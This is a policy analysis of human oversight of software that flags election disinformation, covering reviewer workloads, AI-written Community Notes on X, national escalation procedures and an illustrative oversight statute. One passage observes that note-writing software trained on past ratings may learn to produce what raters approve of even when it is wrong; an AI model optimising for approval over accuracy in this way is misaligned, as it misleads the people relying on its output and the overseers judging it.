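The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work in parallel, without knowing each other's decisions, from those who work in sequence. Working in parallel protects their independence but would double the 182 hours. A second reviewer who saw only the 2,948 posts that the first had approved would need 49 hours, but she would know that a colleague had approved them. Mixing in some posts that the first reviewer rejected would be a sensible compromise.

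Planted test cases can keep reviewers alert and show how well they are doing. Fictional weapons appear on airport security X-ray screens at unpredictable times, and staff learn straight away whether they missed one. An agency could plant posts from past campaigns along with genuine satire and angry but authentic comments. If a reviewer accepted the software's wrong flags on 20% of innocent posts, about 250 planted innocent posts would be enough to estimate that rate to within roughly five percentage points. The tests would have to resemble current campaigns, or reviewers would learn to recognise the tests.

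Smaller caseloads should help too. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, and that no remedy reliably removes it. This supports limiting caseloads but doesn't establish a specific limit. Giving each of the 10,940 flags five minutes would take about 912 hours, or a working week for 23 people. An agency without enough staff for this should flag fewer posts rather than shorten each review.

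It could also hide the software's advice in cases where that advice tends to mislead. Wang and colleagues estimated that this would have reduced automation bias in their knee study by 41.7%. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* reaches a similarly hopeful conclusion about emergency medicine. Both results come from simulations, so they don't show how people would behave if the advice were sometimes hidden.

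Reviewing samples, as Griffin and Stallman proposed for platforms, would take less work than reviewing everything. But the EDPS warns that sampling finds errors only after the decision has taken effect and doesn't help people outside the sample. An agency could use samples to check a tool that sorts posts by topic, but a person should look at every account before the agency refers it to a platform.

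### AI-written Community Notes on X

X's Community Notes provide evidence from a system in everyday use against misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes that add context to a post, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that AI also write notes but that only people rate them. X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025.

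In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, describe how their own AI writer performed in June 2026. It wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, no person had proposed one. On another 30%, only people had proposed notes, so human writers were still needed.

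The raters do act as a check. On the AI writer's main lists of posts, only about 8% to 10% of the posts for which it submitted a note ended up displaying one. Many of the other notes failed because they got too few ratings. A note needs about ten ratings to appear, and 54% of undecided notes had fewer.

But a note stays hidden if nobody reviews it. A state agency could copy this rule by letting a flag expire unless someone approves it. A backlog would then delay action against the campaign without causing any voter to lose her account.

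X also limits how many notes an AI writer may submit each day, based on its record. A writer's score is the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A score of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. An agency could similarly reduce the number of flags a detector may send when reviewers reject too many of them. This would protect reviewers' time and give developers a reason to improve the detector.

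Software trained on reviewers' judgments may learn to produce what reviewers approve of, even when it is wrong. X's note-writing software trains on past ratings and deletes notes that seem unlikely to succeed, so a high approval rate shows only that raters like its notes and doesn't establish that they are true. Similarly, if an agency trained its detector on analysts' past approvals, the detector could learn the analysts' prejudices, and the analysts would then see its flags as confirmation of those prejudices.

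An independent study, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), also measured helpfulness instead of accuracy. The researchers ran their own AI writer for three months and collected 108,169 ratings of its notes and of human notes. On average, raters on the left, right and centre all preferred the AI's notes. But X showed only 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes often arrived later and received fewer ratings.

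The AI had little or no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which would include the fake hospital pictures. It did better on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where Li and Bakker think authoritative sources are easier to find. There may be no such source for a new rumour about a candidate.

People can also improve an AI's draft by commenting on it. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied 19,146 versions of notes that X's AI drafted and then revised after volunteers commented. The revisions generally made the notes more helpful, especially when someone had challenged the draft's main claim. This suggests reviewers should be able to say what is wrong with a flag, not just approve or reject it. However, X showed these notes less often than those written by people or AI alone, partly because too few volunteers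 took part.

Community Notes are a better guide to public corrections than to referrals. Someone may lose her account over a bad referral, which is more serious than a misleading sentence added to a post. One or two officials from the same agency may review a flag, rather than the many people with different politics who rate each note. Replacing those officials with a crowd would be difficult, because the agency would have to show strangers its evidence about the accounts, and the campaign's operators could sign up as raters.

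## Who should decide to escalate, and how quickly?

Someone with no stake in the election should approve any step that officials can't easily undo, such as naming a foreign government. Milder steps can start sooner, as long as a person reviews them promptly and they lapse without that review. None of the five arrangements below divides decisions exactly this way. They differ in who decides, how strong the case must be and how long the decision may take.

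| Arrangement | Who decides | Threshold | Deadline | Later scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: warning the public | A panel of senior officials | An incident threatens a free and fair election | None | The panel's own report, with a public version |
| France: court order | One judge | An obviously false claim, spread artificially, obviously endangers the vote | 48 hours | An appeal, with another 48 hours to decide it |
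| EU: crisis measures | The European Commission, on a recommendation from national regulators | A serious threat to public security or public health | 48 hours for the regulators' vote | Reports to the European Parliament and Council; EU courts |
| Britain: warning a candidate | Electoral Commission staff | A "significant" deepfake | Three hours, as an aim | No special procedure announced |
| Romania: annulling an election | The Constitutional Court | Serious breaches of the rules for a fair vote | None in the 2024 case | No appeal |

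### Canada's panel of officials

Canada set up the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol in 2019 to warn voters of a serious attack on an election without letting ministers control the announcement during their own campaigns. The panel that decided whether to issue a warning consisted of the head of the civil service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. Nobody, not even the prime minister, could veto its decision (Government of Canada, 2019). All five members had to agree, and officials told the National Observer that they saw a public warning as a last resort.

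The Government of Canada has since replaced the protocol with its *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections (CRTE)*, which keeps the panel and adds a sixth member from outside government. The panel still leads the response only in the "caretaker period", which begins when Parliament dissolves and usually ends when it is clear who will govern.

Before announcing anything, the panel considers how badly the incident undermines a free and fair election, whether it could damage trust in the result, and how confident officials are in the intelligence. The Government of Canada's *Key Considerations for Panel Decisions* adds practical factors, including how far a claim has spread, whether anyone has already debunked it and how close polling day is. There are no numerical cut-offs. The government's *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair* says the threshold is "intentionally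 high", partly because an announcement could itself influence the election.

The panel has never made such an announcement. It met eight times around the April 2025 election and found that no incident threatened the vote, according to the Privy Council Office's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election* (2025). But it did far more below the threshold than in earlier elections, having officials hold five weekly press briefings and contact parties, platforms and foreign embassies.

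The case of Joe Tay, a Conservative candidate, shows how long even these smaller steps can take. In December 2024 Chinese authorities offered a reward for his arrest, and a campaign against him continued online during the election period. On 31 March officials briefed journalists about digital repression in general without mentioning him, because few people were engaging with the posts and the panel wanted to protect his privacy. On 17 April the panel decided that enough incidents had accumulated to tell the public about his case. Officials did so at their next scheduled briefing on 21 April, a week before election day and on the last day of advance voting.

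The panel had good reasons to wait in March. The four days between the decision and the briefing are harder to justify, since some people voted in that time. Once an agency decides voters should know something, it shouldn't wait for a weekly slot to tell them.

### What the Hogue inquiry changed

Justice Marie-Josée Hogue led a public inquiry into foreign interference in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections. She found that interference hadn't changed which party won either election, though it might have affected a few constituencies. In her final report, in January 2025, she called information manipulation the biggest risk to Canadian democracy. She found that the public hardly knew the panel's members and didn't always understand that civil servants are non-partisan. She recommended adding to the panel a distinguished Canadian whom people would trust to make an announcement.

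The Government of Canada's *Findings and recommendations* reports that an independent review of the 2019 election had already recorded the complaint that eminent Canadians, such as former judges, should sit on the panel instead of civil servants.

The panel tried to act on Hogue's recommendation before the 2025 election. On 5 March it wrote to party leaders in the House of Commons and to leaders in the Senate, but it needed all of them to agree and they didn't. Under the new directive, the government must still seek consensus on the outside member, but the panel can operate without that member. The seat could therefore stay empty during a bitter campaign, when an outsider would be most useful.

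Scrutiny after elections may also have weakened. The old protocol required an independent review after each election. The new directive requires only a report by the panel, which goes to the prime minister and a security committee of parliamentarians before a version is made public. Outside reviewers had pushed the panel to communicate more and to consider steps short of an announcement, so dropping the independent review would be a loss.

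### A French judge with 48 hours

*LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (Journal officiel, 2018) allows a prosecutor, candidate, party or anyone else with a sufficient interest to ask a judge to stop a false claim from spreading before a national election. The judge must rule within 48 hours of the application, and an appeal court has another 48 hours. Ordinary urgent proceedings can take several weeks, according to the French government's *Étude d'impact* (2026).

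The Constitutional Council kept the procedure narrow by requiring that both the falsity and the risk to the vote be obvious. The judge must also choose the effective measure that restricts expression least.

The first ruling under the law came on 17 May 2019, when the Paris court decided a case about a tweet the interior minister had posted 16 days earlier. The court's 48-hour deadline runs from the application, not from the post, so a fast ruling can't help much if nobody applies quickly. The court refused to order the tweet's removal, partly because people had challenged the minister immediately and voters could compare the versions.

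The law professor Morgane Daury-Fauveau identified an awkward consequence of this reasoning: the more effectively journalists correct a claim, the harder it becomes to get an order against it. She concluded that the reasoning had made the procedure useless, because nearly every false claim online meets a reply. That goes too far, since the public debate was only one of the court's reasons for refusing, and a rebuttal may not reach the people who saw the original claim.

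Some French politicians had doubted from the start that one judge could decide such cases in two days. *Avis fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Frassa, 2018) set out the Senate law committee's objections to the bill, including that the procedure would be ineffective and possibly dangerous. In the lower house, *Amendement n° CL1* (Le Grip, Breton and colleagues, 2018) proposed having three judges decide because of the complexity and quantity of the data, but deputies rejected it.

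Two days is probably enough for an obvious forgery. In the hospital case, the candidate could show that the pictures are AI-generated, but she might have to reveal medical information to her opponents to prove that she is well. The judge would also need evidence that the pictures are being spread artificially. VIGINUM could supply it quickly for an operation it already knew, but perhaps not for a new one.

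The French government's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), a bill that reached the Senate in July, would extend the procedure to all political elections. The current law doesn't cover local elections, so the candidates whom foreign operations targeted in March 2026 couldn't use the procedure. The bill would also create a similar procedure outside election periods for serious and imminent threats to certain national interests, including the "regular functioning" of institutions.

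The bill would remove the 48-hour limit from the statute and let the government set the deadlines by decree. Without Parliament's approval, the government could then change how long judges have to rule, which is questionable because its members may be standing in the election.

### The EU's crisis mechanism

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission require very large platforms and search engines to act in a crisis, but only if the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, first recommends it. The Commission chairs the Board but has no vote. The Board must vote within 48 hours of a request from its chair, but the Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

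The Commission can require a platform to assess how its service contributes to the threat, take proportionate measures and report back. It can't choose the specific measures, so it couldn't use Article 36 to order a platform to remove the hospital rumour. The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them once for up to three more. It must publish its decision and report to the European Parliament and Council.

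The threat must affect the EU or a significant part of it, so even a large campaign in one country might not qualify as a crisis. The DSA's preamble lists war, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. When concerns about TikTok arose during Romania's presidential election in 2024, the Commission ordered the company to preserve data and then opened an investigation under the DSA's ordinary rules.

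Article 36 is therefore best for a threat that lasts for weeks and involves several platforms, and would be a poor way to respond to a deepfake on the night before a vote.

### Three hours to warn a candidate

Britain's Electoral Commission wants to tell candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of posting, because that is roughly how long one takes to go viral. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, described the plan in October 2026 (Ball, 2026, *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours*). Commission staff check the posts that the software flags and decide which ones meet the threshold for telling a candidate or party.

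The pilot at the May 2026 local elections gives some idea of the workload. The software analysed about three million posts and flagged 147. Staff judged ten of them "really quite misleading" and referred them to social media companies or the police. They took no further action on the other 93% or so, though some of those may have been deepfakes too trivial to pursue. The figures don't show how many misleading posts the software missed.

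At ten minutes each, one person could check 147 flags in about 25 hours. That workload is manageable, but the deadline is harder to meet, because someone must review a deepfake that appears at midnight before 3 a.m. A general election would also produce far more posts.

The Commission aims to be "perpetrator neutral", which saves a lot of time. Staff can establish that a candidate never said something without knowing who made the video, which may take months to find out. Rangarajan also said that the Commission shouldn't arbitrate between candidates' rival claims. His example was a fake video in Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly appeared to announce that she was withdrawing and that the vote was cancelled.

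Warning a candidate is also one of the mildest responses. If staff are wrong, the candidate can object before any post is removed. But the Commission also refers some content to platforms, and those referrals need more care than a warning. It hasn't announced any outside check on decisions to warn or refer, and Rangarajan doubts that his organisation is the right one to do large-scale monitoring.

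### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a little-known pro-Russian candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign. On 6 December, with the second round two days away and Romanians abroad already voting, the Court annulled the whole election.

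The documents described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to people who promoted Georgescu. He had reported spending nothing on his campaign. The Court found that this had misled voters and given him an unfair advantage. Alliance4Europe found that Telegram groups had coached supporters to exploit TikTok's algorithm, and that his account gained 98 million views in under three months.

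This is good evidence of manipulation but weaker evidence of who was responsible. The released documents compared the campaign with Russian operations elsewhere but did not prove that Russia ran this one. Later in December, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The Court could argue that it needed to establish only an unfair campaign, not a foreign sponsor, but then it would be important to explain how much unfairness justifies cancelling millions of votes.

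Georgescu had little opportunity to contest the evidence before the Constitutional Court acted on its own initiative, and he had no right of appeal under the constitution. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights declared his complaint inadmissible because the Convention's right to free elections applies to legislative elections and not to Romania's presidential election. The European Court therefore never decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

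The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published an urgent report on such annulments in January 2025. It advised courts to annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, to set out the violations and evidence precisely, and not to rely solely on classified intelligence, which the public can't verify. The report didn't judge the facts of the Romanian case.

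The French government's impact study cites Romania as proof that online manipulation can affect whether a national election is valid. The Romanian case is an equally good argument for acting earlier. During the campaign, investigators could have examined Georgescu's undeclared spending, and platforms could have dealt with coordinated accounts. By 6 December, the Court could only let a suspect result stand or cancel votes cast in good faith.

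### Nine minutes and six days

Responses can be much slower than false claims, as two examples from Alliance4Europe show. When a town hall caught fire in Limoges, France, the first English-language post blaming immigrants appeared nine minutes after the first report of the fire. In Sweden, X took six days to remove the Matriochka videos.

These figures come from separate incidents, so they don't show how far a response lagged behind a particular claim. The nine minutes measure when a claim appeared, not when many people saw it. Its author may have been an ordinary bigot rather than a foreign operator. No public authority could responsibly establish the cause of a fire in nine minutes.

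The six days don't show that human review was too slow, either. If a reviewer had needed two hours to check the videos, that would have been about 1.4% of the delay. Alliance4Europe's other figures suggest that platforms' willingness to act matters more:

- In Poland's 2025 presidential election, X had suspended four of 279 fake accounts a month after the operation began.
- In Hungary's 2026 election, Meta removed 73% of the items reported to it, often within a day.
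- Google removed none of 15 identical adverts in the same Hungarian election.
- Bluesky now removes Matriochka's posts before they gain visibility.

These samples are small and cover different kinds of content, but they suggest that legal safeguards don't cause most of the delay. A government that wants faster action should first find out which steps take the most time.

### The case for acting automatically, and for waiting

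Automatic action makes most sense when a person has already made the difficult judgement. Once an expert has confirmed that a video imitates a real newspaper, software can find identical copies within seconds, and requiring a reviewer to examine each one would mainly help the forger. Speed also matters more as an election approaches. A fake announcement that voting has been cancelled could stop people from voting before a judge has begun to review the case.

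Waiting has advantages besides accuracy. Early reports of an event are often confused, and a claim that looks false at first may turn out to be true. A hasty denial can then damage trust more than the original claim did. Canada's panel said nothing specific about a Russian network of websites because it worried about drawing attention to campaigns that few people had seen. Watching for longer can also help investigators trace the source, which is why French officials prefer it outside election periods.

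How quickly officials can safely act depends on what they have to establish. An election authority knows the date of the vote and can refute a false one in minutes. A candidate can usually say within hours whether a recording is fake, though her denial isn't proof. Establishing who runs 300 accounts may take weeks. A single deadline would be too slow for correcting the polling date or too fast for identifying who runs the accounts.

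Governments can settle much of the escalation process before a disinformation campaign starts. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute want monitoring indicators and severity thresholds to determine when officials escalate an AI-related threat. They based their recommendations on research, 25 expert interviews and a simulated security incident. Agreed thresholds would save time and make it harder for officials to lower the threshold when a claim embarrasses the government.

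### Reversible steps first

A compromise would let mild measures begin quickly while severe ones wait for approval. In the hospital case, an analyst could confirm by noon that the pictures are AI-generated and warn the candidate, and the platform could stop recommending posts that contain the pictures. By the next morning, reviewers might find signs of central control in 120 of the 300 accounts and conclude that real voters run the other 180. The platform would restore the voters' posts to normal reach. Someone with more authority would then decide whether to ask the platform to suspend the 120 accounts and whether to name a foreign state.

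This would reduce the reach of each of the 180 voters for 24 hours, or 4,320 hours in total. If the platform instead suspended everyone and took six days to correct the mistake, the voters would lose 25,920 hours of account access. An hour of reduced reach is also much less serious than an hour of suspension, because people can still post and their followers can still find them.

A step that is reversible five weeks before an election may not be reversible on the last day of the campaign, because restoring a post after the vote doesn't help. The time allowed for review should therefore shrink as polling day approaches, perhaps to two or three hours, and a restriction should lapse if nobody confirms it in time. France's 48-hour deadline would be too slow for a claim that appears the night before the vote.

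If restrictions expire automatically, an attacker could launch dozens of decoy campaigns at once and wait for the restrictions to lapse while reviewers worked through the backlog. Reviewers would have to deal with the most widely seen posts first, and some harmful ones would get through. Automatic expiry is still better than leaving restrictions in place indefinitely, which would allow an understaffed agency to silence people by not reviewing their cases.

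Officials could also turn a temporary measure into a permanent one by renewing it every day. The first renewal should require a new decision by someone else, and the second should require the same approval as a suspension.

The law has to treat governments and platforms differently. A platform can briefly demote posts under its own terms of service, but a government needs a legal basis to compel it to do so, even if the restriction is short.

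Prior approval can be quick if a judge or independent official is on call during the last week of a campaign, as judges already are for urgent criminal cases in many countries. Public attribution should always wait for approval, because people may still remember an accusation after the government withdraws it.

### When ministers are candidates

Ministers who are running for office shouldn't decide which false claims about the election deserve a response. Canada's panel keeps them out of the decision, but some suspicion can remain because the prime minister appoints the officials on it. The Hogue inquiry heard that in 2019 a government official asked Facebook to remove a false article about Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, and that Facebook did so. The article may well have deserved removal, but a rival candidate could reasonably ask whether officials would have made the same request for her.

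In April 2025, officials announced that a popular WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party was spreading stories about Prime Minister Mark Carney, who was seeking election. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs' *Evidence of meeting #19 for Procedure and House Affairs* records a dispute over the wording of the notice. The Conservative MP Michael Cooper said that the notice made Carney sound like a victim, although the stories mostly praised him and had drawn an estimated one to three million views. Nathalie Drouin, a panel member, replied that some stories were positive and some negative, and that officials reported the facts without judging which were which.

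Officials shouldn't exaggerate a campaign's support for a candidate, but leaving out whom it favours isn't neutral. Voters would react differently to news that a foreign state was attacking the prime minister than to news that it was praising him. A notice should describe both the critical and the supportive posts and say roughly what share each makes up.

Canada's new directive requires the panel to give all the main party leaders the same briefing before it makes an announcement. This is useful because otherwise the governing party could prepare its reaction while its rivals learned the news from journalists. But the rule applies only to the panel's own announcements, so it would not have covered the Carney notice, which came from a routine briefing. It should extend to any official statement about a candidate.

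Other countries' arrangements have conflicts too. In France, a government minister posted the disputed tweet, so an independent judge was clearly the right person to hear the complaint. In Romania, the prime minister had come third in the election that the Court annulled, and Iohannis stayed in office beyond the end of his term because there was no elected successor. Both facts gave Georgescu's supporters a reason to distrust the outcome, though neither shows that anyone acted in bad faith. The European Commission can also have a stake in an election, since its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was her party's lead candidate in the 2024 European elections.

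New Zealand gives its electoral authority a bigger role. The Electoral Commission's *Principles and protocols for GCSB and NZSIS* covers when the country's two intelligence agencies should approach the Chief Electoral Officer about foreign interference. An independent election official is well placed to receive such a warning, but may need help assessing secret intelligence.

The conflict can also lead a government to do too little. If a foreign campaign praises the prime minister, ministers may gain by keeping quiet. An independent decision-maker therefore needs to see the cases that officials propose to leave alone, as well as the ones they want to escalate.

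## How could a human oversight duty be drafted?

A human oversight duty should be precise enough for an outsider to tell whether an agency has obeyed it. It should identify the step that a person must review, the evidence the reviewer must see and the official who answers for mistakes. Existing disinformation laws are poor models because many of them focus on punishing speakers.

### What disinformation laws contain

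In *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) built a dataset of 409 measures on false, misleading or harmful online content from 1995 to 2025. They searched country by country, mostly in English, and coded each measure on more than 70 variables. A second expert checked a sample from each region. The dataset includes 271 binding laws, as well as proposals, voluntary codes and policy reports. It leaves out state and provincial laws, a significant gap for the United States and India.

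Governments adopted or proposed 11 such measures in 2016 and 71 in 2025. The powers in them are mostly punitive:

| Power | Measures | Share of all 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Impose fines | 287 | 70% |
| Imprison people | 242 | 59% |
| Require removal | 169 | 41% |
| Require a correction | 107 | 26% |
| Decide officially what is true | 104 | 25% |

The shares are probably higher among binding laws, since the total includes reports that give nobody any powers.

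The dataset can't show how many laws require a person to check an AI system's output, because Abbas and colleagues recorded oversight arrangements only as free text, which they plan to turn into comparable categories. They did count rights of appeal. Of the 97 measures that let an official body decide what is true and had complete coding, 68 (70%) expressly allow judicial review or appeal, compared with 96 of the 240 others (40%). An express right may be of little use if the courts are slow or not independent, and people may be able to appeal under general law even if a measure doesn't mention it. But an appeal comes after the decision, so it can't replace a check before an agency refers someone's account.

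Courts have struck down several laws that let the state decide what is true, including India's fact-check rule and, in November 2025, a Mongolian criminal provision. The dataset records no case of a court striking down a measure that regulates how platforms run their systems. The cases are few, but they suggest that an oversight duty should avoid letting officials decide what is true. Expiry dates are rare outside Covid-19 laws, so a drafter who wants one will find few precedents.

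### A Lithuanian specification

AICP-FIMI is a Lithuanian project to detect bots, troll farms and coordinated accounts around elections. In June 2026, researchers at Mykolas Romeris University (MRU) analysed the law that would apply to it. The annexes to MRU's *Regulatory Mapping and Related Analysis* are detailed enough to help someone draft a statute.

The main report treats the system purely as an early-warning tool. It can't remove posts, suspend accounts or declare anything illegal. Anyone who wants to take such a step needs a separate legal basis, the authority to decide and proper safeguards. The annexes add practical rules:

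- A person must verify that an account is a bot before anyone takes significant action, which includes reporting it to a platform.
- The screen must show why the software flagged the account, such as more than 500 posts an hour, instead of an unexplained score.
- Software agents that gather data can't change anything, and a person must authorise high-risk actions such as a public alert.
- The system must keep a log that nobody can alter.
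- Testers must check whether it flags particular language or ethnic groups too often.

Counting a report to a platform as significant action is the most valuable of these rules because it would prohibit the unreviewed reports that Kosack and Krüger's NATO design allows.

MRU bases the human check on a 2022 EU Court of Justice ruling about airline passenger data (case C-817/19). The Court held that a person must individually review every automated match before the authorities act on it. MRU goes too far in treating this as a rule for bot detection, because the Court was interpreting a directive on passenger data. But the case shows that the law can require individual review even when software screens millions of people.

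The specification is much vaguer about the review itself. It doesn't set out what evidence the reviewer must open, how long she should have, whether she can refuse or who is responsible for her mistakes. She could comply just by reading the text "500 posts an hour" and clicking "confirm". MRU also warns that the software may misclassify a passionate activist as a sophisticated bot. It insists that people affected by a decision need an explanation and a remedy, but doesn't include a procedure for providing either.

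The document is inconsistent on two points. The main report leaves open whether the system is high-risk under the AI Act, while the annexes call this likely because it operates around elections. The European Commission's draft guidelines suggest otherwise, so a national duty shouldn't depend on the classification. More seriously, the main report rules out automated enforcement, but a checklist in the annexes tells developers not to switch on automated takedowns until other AI agents can check the system's compliance, which implies they could do so later. A statute would have to settle whether software may ever take down content on its own.

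### Ukraine's drafts

Marushchak, Petrov and Khoperiya, in *Countering AI-powered disinformation through national regulation*, defend a Ukrainian law on disinformation as an emergency response to Russia's invasion, provided it respects international law and free speech. They don't set out the law's clauses, but they propose that the state lead on public awareness, official communication and sanctions, platforms on detection and flagging, and civil society on fact-checking.

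Khoperiya and her co-authors would keep the state out of the lead role in fact-checking and require detection criteria to be public, which are both good safeguards. But they propose blocking accounts as an "informational sanction" without making anyone responsible for first checking whether the software is right. They also want fact-checkers to examine suspected fake news before it spreads, so a lawful post could be held up merely because software flagged it. Khoperiya is deputy head of Ukraine's state Center for Countering Disinformation, so she has an interest in how much power the state gets.

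Critics have described the clauses of earlier Ukrainian proposals in more detail. The media freedom representative of the OSCE (2020), a European security organisation, expressed concern about a draft law that the culture ministry put forward in January 2020. That May, DFRLab warned in *The pitfalls of Ukraine’s new concept bill on countering disinformation* (2020) that a proposed definition of "mass information disseminator" could cover almost any social media user, who would then have to verify everything they posted.

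The proposals centred on an information commissioner. According to Kyiv Post's *EuroIntegrators*, the commissioner would have depended on the cabinet and could have asked a court to stop media from spreading information. Transparency International Ukraine objected to a clause that would have required people, before widely publishing important information, to verify it with its "owner" and check that the commissioner's website didn't list it as disinformation. If a nurse leaked proof that the candidate in the hospital case really was ill, a journalist who followed this rule might expose her.

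Other critics wanted courts to have a larger role. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) recommended in *Ukraine* that nobody be held responsible without a court finding. Barata Mir found in *Legal analysis of the draft law “On Changes to Some Legislative Acts”* that a separate Ukrainian bill on information threats lacked judicial oversight and due process.

The proposals already left decisions to a human commissioner, so requiring "human review" would have changed little. Their main faults were that they covered too many people and let someone dependent on the government judge what was true. A drafter needs to fix those faults before deciding how reviewers should work.

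### An illustrative duty

The clauses below are illustrative. No government has proposed them, and the numbers are starting points for debate. The clauses would bind public bodies, but not platforms acting on their own initiative.

> 1. This Act applies to every public body, including security services, that uses software to look for disinformation or foreign information campaigns. It creates no power to monitor, refer or restrict.
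>
> 2. A body must not select, flag or refer content because it criticises a government, party, candidate or policy. Falsity alone is not a ground for referral. Before referring an account, the body must have evidence that the account has a foreign link and deceives people about who runs it or how it spreads content. An election regulator may also refer a forged recording or false voting instructions, whoever made them.

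Clause 2 protects opinions, satire and honest mistakes, and in most cases it does so without requiring officials to decide what is true. The Act could let analysts study a network for 30 days before they need evidence of a foreign link, and an independent approver could extend the period to 90 days for an unfamiliar operation.

> 3. Before taking any step in the table, a body must complete the review beside it.

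| Step | Review |
|---|---|
| Keep a person's posts for more than seven days | One reviewer confirms that the case needs them |
| Warn a candidate or publish a correction | One reviewer checks the claim and the evidence |
| Refer an account to a platform | Two reviewers examine the account separately, and both approve |
| Name a foreign state or seek a removal order | Two reviewers approve, then someone independent of the government |

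> 4. A reviewer must open the account and the evidence behind the flag, look for an innocent explanation, and record a first view before seeing the software's score. The reviewer must then write reasons specific to that account.
>
> 5. Reviewers must know the relevant language, the country's politics and the software's error rates. The body must set and publish a daily limit on each reviewer's cases, based on tests of accuracy. A reviewer may refuse to approve any account. Nobody may penalise a reviewer for refusing, and no minister or political adviser may instruct a reviewer.
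>
> 6. The body must name a senior official who is accountable for the choice of software, the reviewers' workload and every referral.

The power to refuse is weak if a manager can pass the case to someone more compliant, so the body should need new evidence before it tries again after a refusal. Clause 6 makes it harder to blame an analyst for mistakes she had no time to catch.

> 7. The body must log each flag, the software version, the evidence, each reviewer's first and final views, the reasons, and all contact with platforms. Within 30 days of clearing a person, it must delete their posts and replace their name in the log with a code.
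>
> 8. Outside testers must measure how often the software wrongly flags authentic accounts, by language and political allegiance. They must do this before its first use, after every significant change and at least every six months. The body must publish the results, and must stop using the software if it exceeds error limits set in advance.

MRU proposes both a permanent log and automatic deletion of raw data, but doesn't explain what happens to personal data inside the log. Clause 7 keeps a record of the decision but no file on the voter. MRU would also log the AI's written reasoning. That could help testers, but a model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached its answer, so the log needs the evidence itself.

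Good logs would also help answer accusations of bias. By July 2026, officials in Singapore had issued 146 correction directions under the country's disinformation law, and had used it repeatedly against a few people and organisations. Abbas and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was selective enforcement, repeated breaches or both. A log that also recorded the cases officials decided not to pursue would make this easier to judge.

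Tests for political skew need large samples. Suppose testers run the software on 2,000 real accounts that support the government and 2,000 that support the opposition. If it flags 20 government supporters and 40 opposition supporters, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 200 accounts on each side, a difference between two flags and four could easily be due to chance. The software might also flag more opposition supporters because they coordinate their posts more often, so testers should add pairs of invented accounts that behave identically but support different parties.

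> 9. The body must tell a person that it has referred their account, and give its main reasons, as soon as the platform acts or within seven days, whichever is earlier. An independent approver may delay the reasons, but not the notice, for up to 90 days if disclosing them would help a foreign operator. A new reviewer must decide any objection within 48 hours, or 12 hours in the last week before a vote. The person may then go to court. If an objection succeeds, the body must withdraw the referral and tell everyone who received it.
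>
> 10. A body must not act on a contractor's or partner's flag unless its own reviewers can see the evidence and error rates behind it and have carried out the review in clause 3. A contractor must not contact platforms on the body's behalf.
>
> 11. A body must stop using the software two years after Parliament last approved its use. Parliament may renew its approval after a public report on errors, refusals and successful objections.

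Once a platform suspends a fake account, the account's operators know they have been noticed, so hiding the referral gains little. But if the reasons stay secret for 90 days, a real voter whose account is mistaken for a fake may have to object without knowing those reasons.

A contractor may claim that its software is a trade secret. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled that such a claim can't justify a blanket refusal to explain an automated decision to the person affected (case C-203/22). A company can instead give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. Clause 10 should take a similar approach, because a reviewer can't properly check evidence that a contractor won't show her.

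Under clause 11, permission to use the software expires but the Act stays in force. If the whole Act lapsed, an agency with other legal powers could continue monitoring without the safeguards.

Vaguer wording would let an agency comply without protecting anyone:

| Weak wording | What an agency could do | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate human oversight" | Have a supervisor skim 300 usernames | Reviewers see the underlying evidence and record reasons before referral |
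| "Harmful disinformation" | Search for criticism of hospital policy | The account must deceive people about who runs it or how it spreads content |
| "Suitably trained staff" | Give reviewers an hour's online course | Reviewers know the language, the politics and the error rates, and may refuse |
| "Keep adequate records" | Write "high score" beside every name | Log the evidence, both views and the reasons |
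| "Take steps to prevent bias" | Run one small test before launch | Outside testers publish error rates every six months |
| "Notify users where appropriate" | Notify nobody | Notify each person when the platform acts, or within seven days |

### The fake-account network under the draft

In the hospital case, foreign operators run 120 of the 300 flagged accounts and real voters run the other 180. One of the voters is a nurse who campaigns against hospital closures. The software flagged her because she schedules her posts for the same times each day and has shared links from two of the fake local newspapers.

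The agency may investigate because the newspapers are fake and share a server with an earlier foreign operation. If it had started by searching for everyone who complains about hospitals, it would have broken clause 2 before any reviewer saw a flag.

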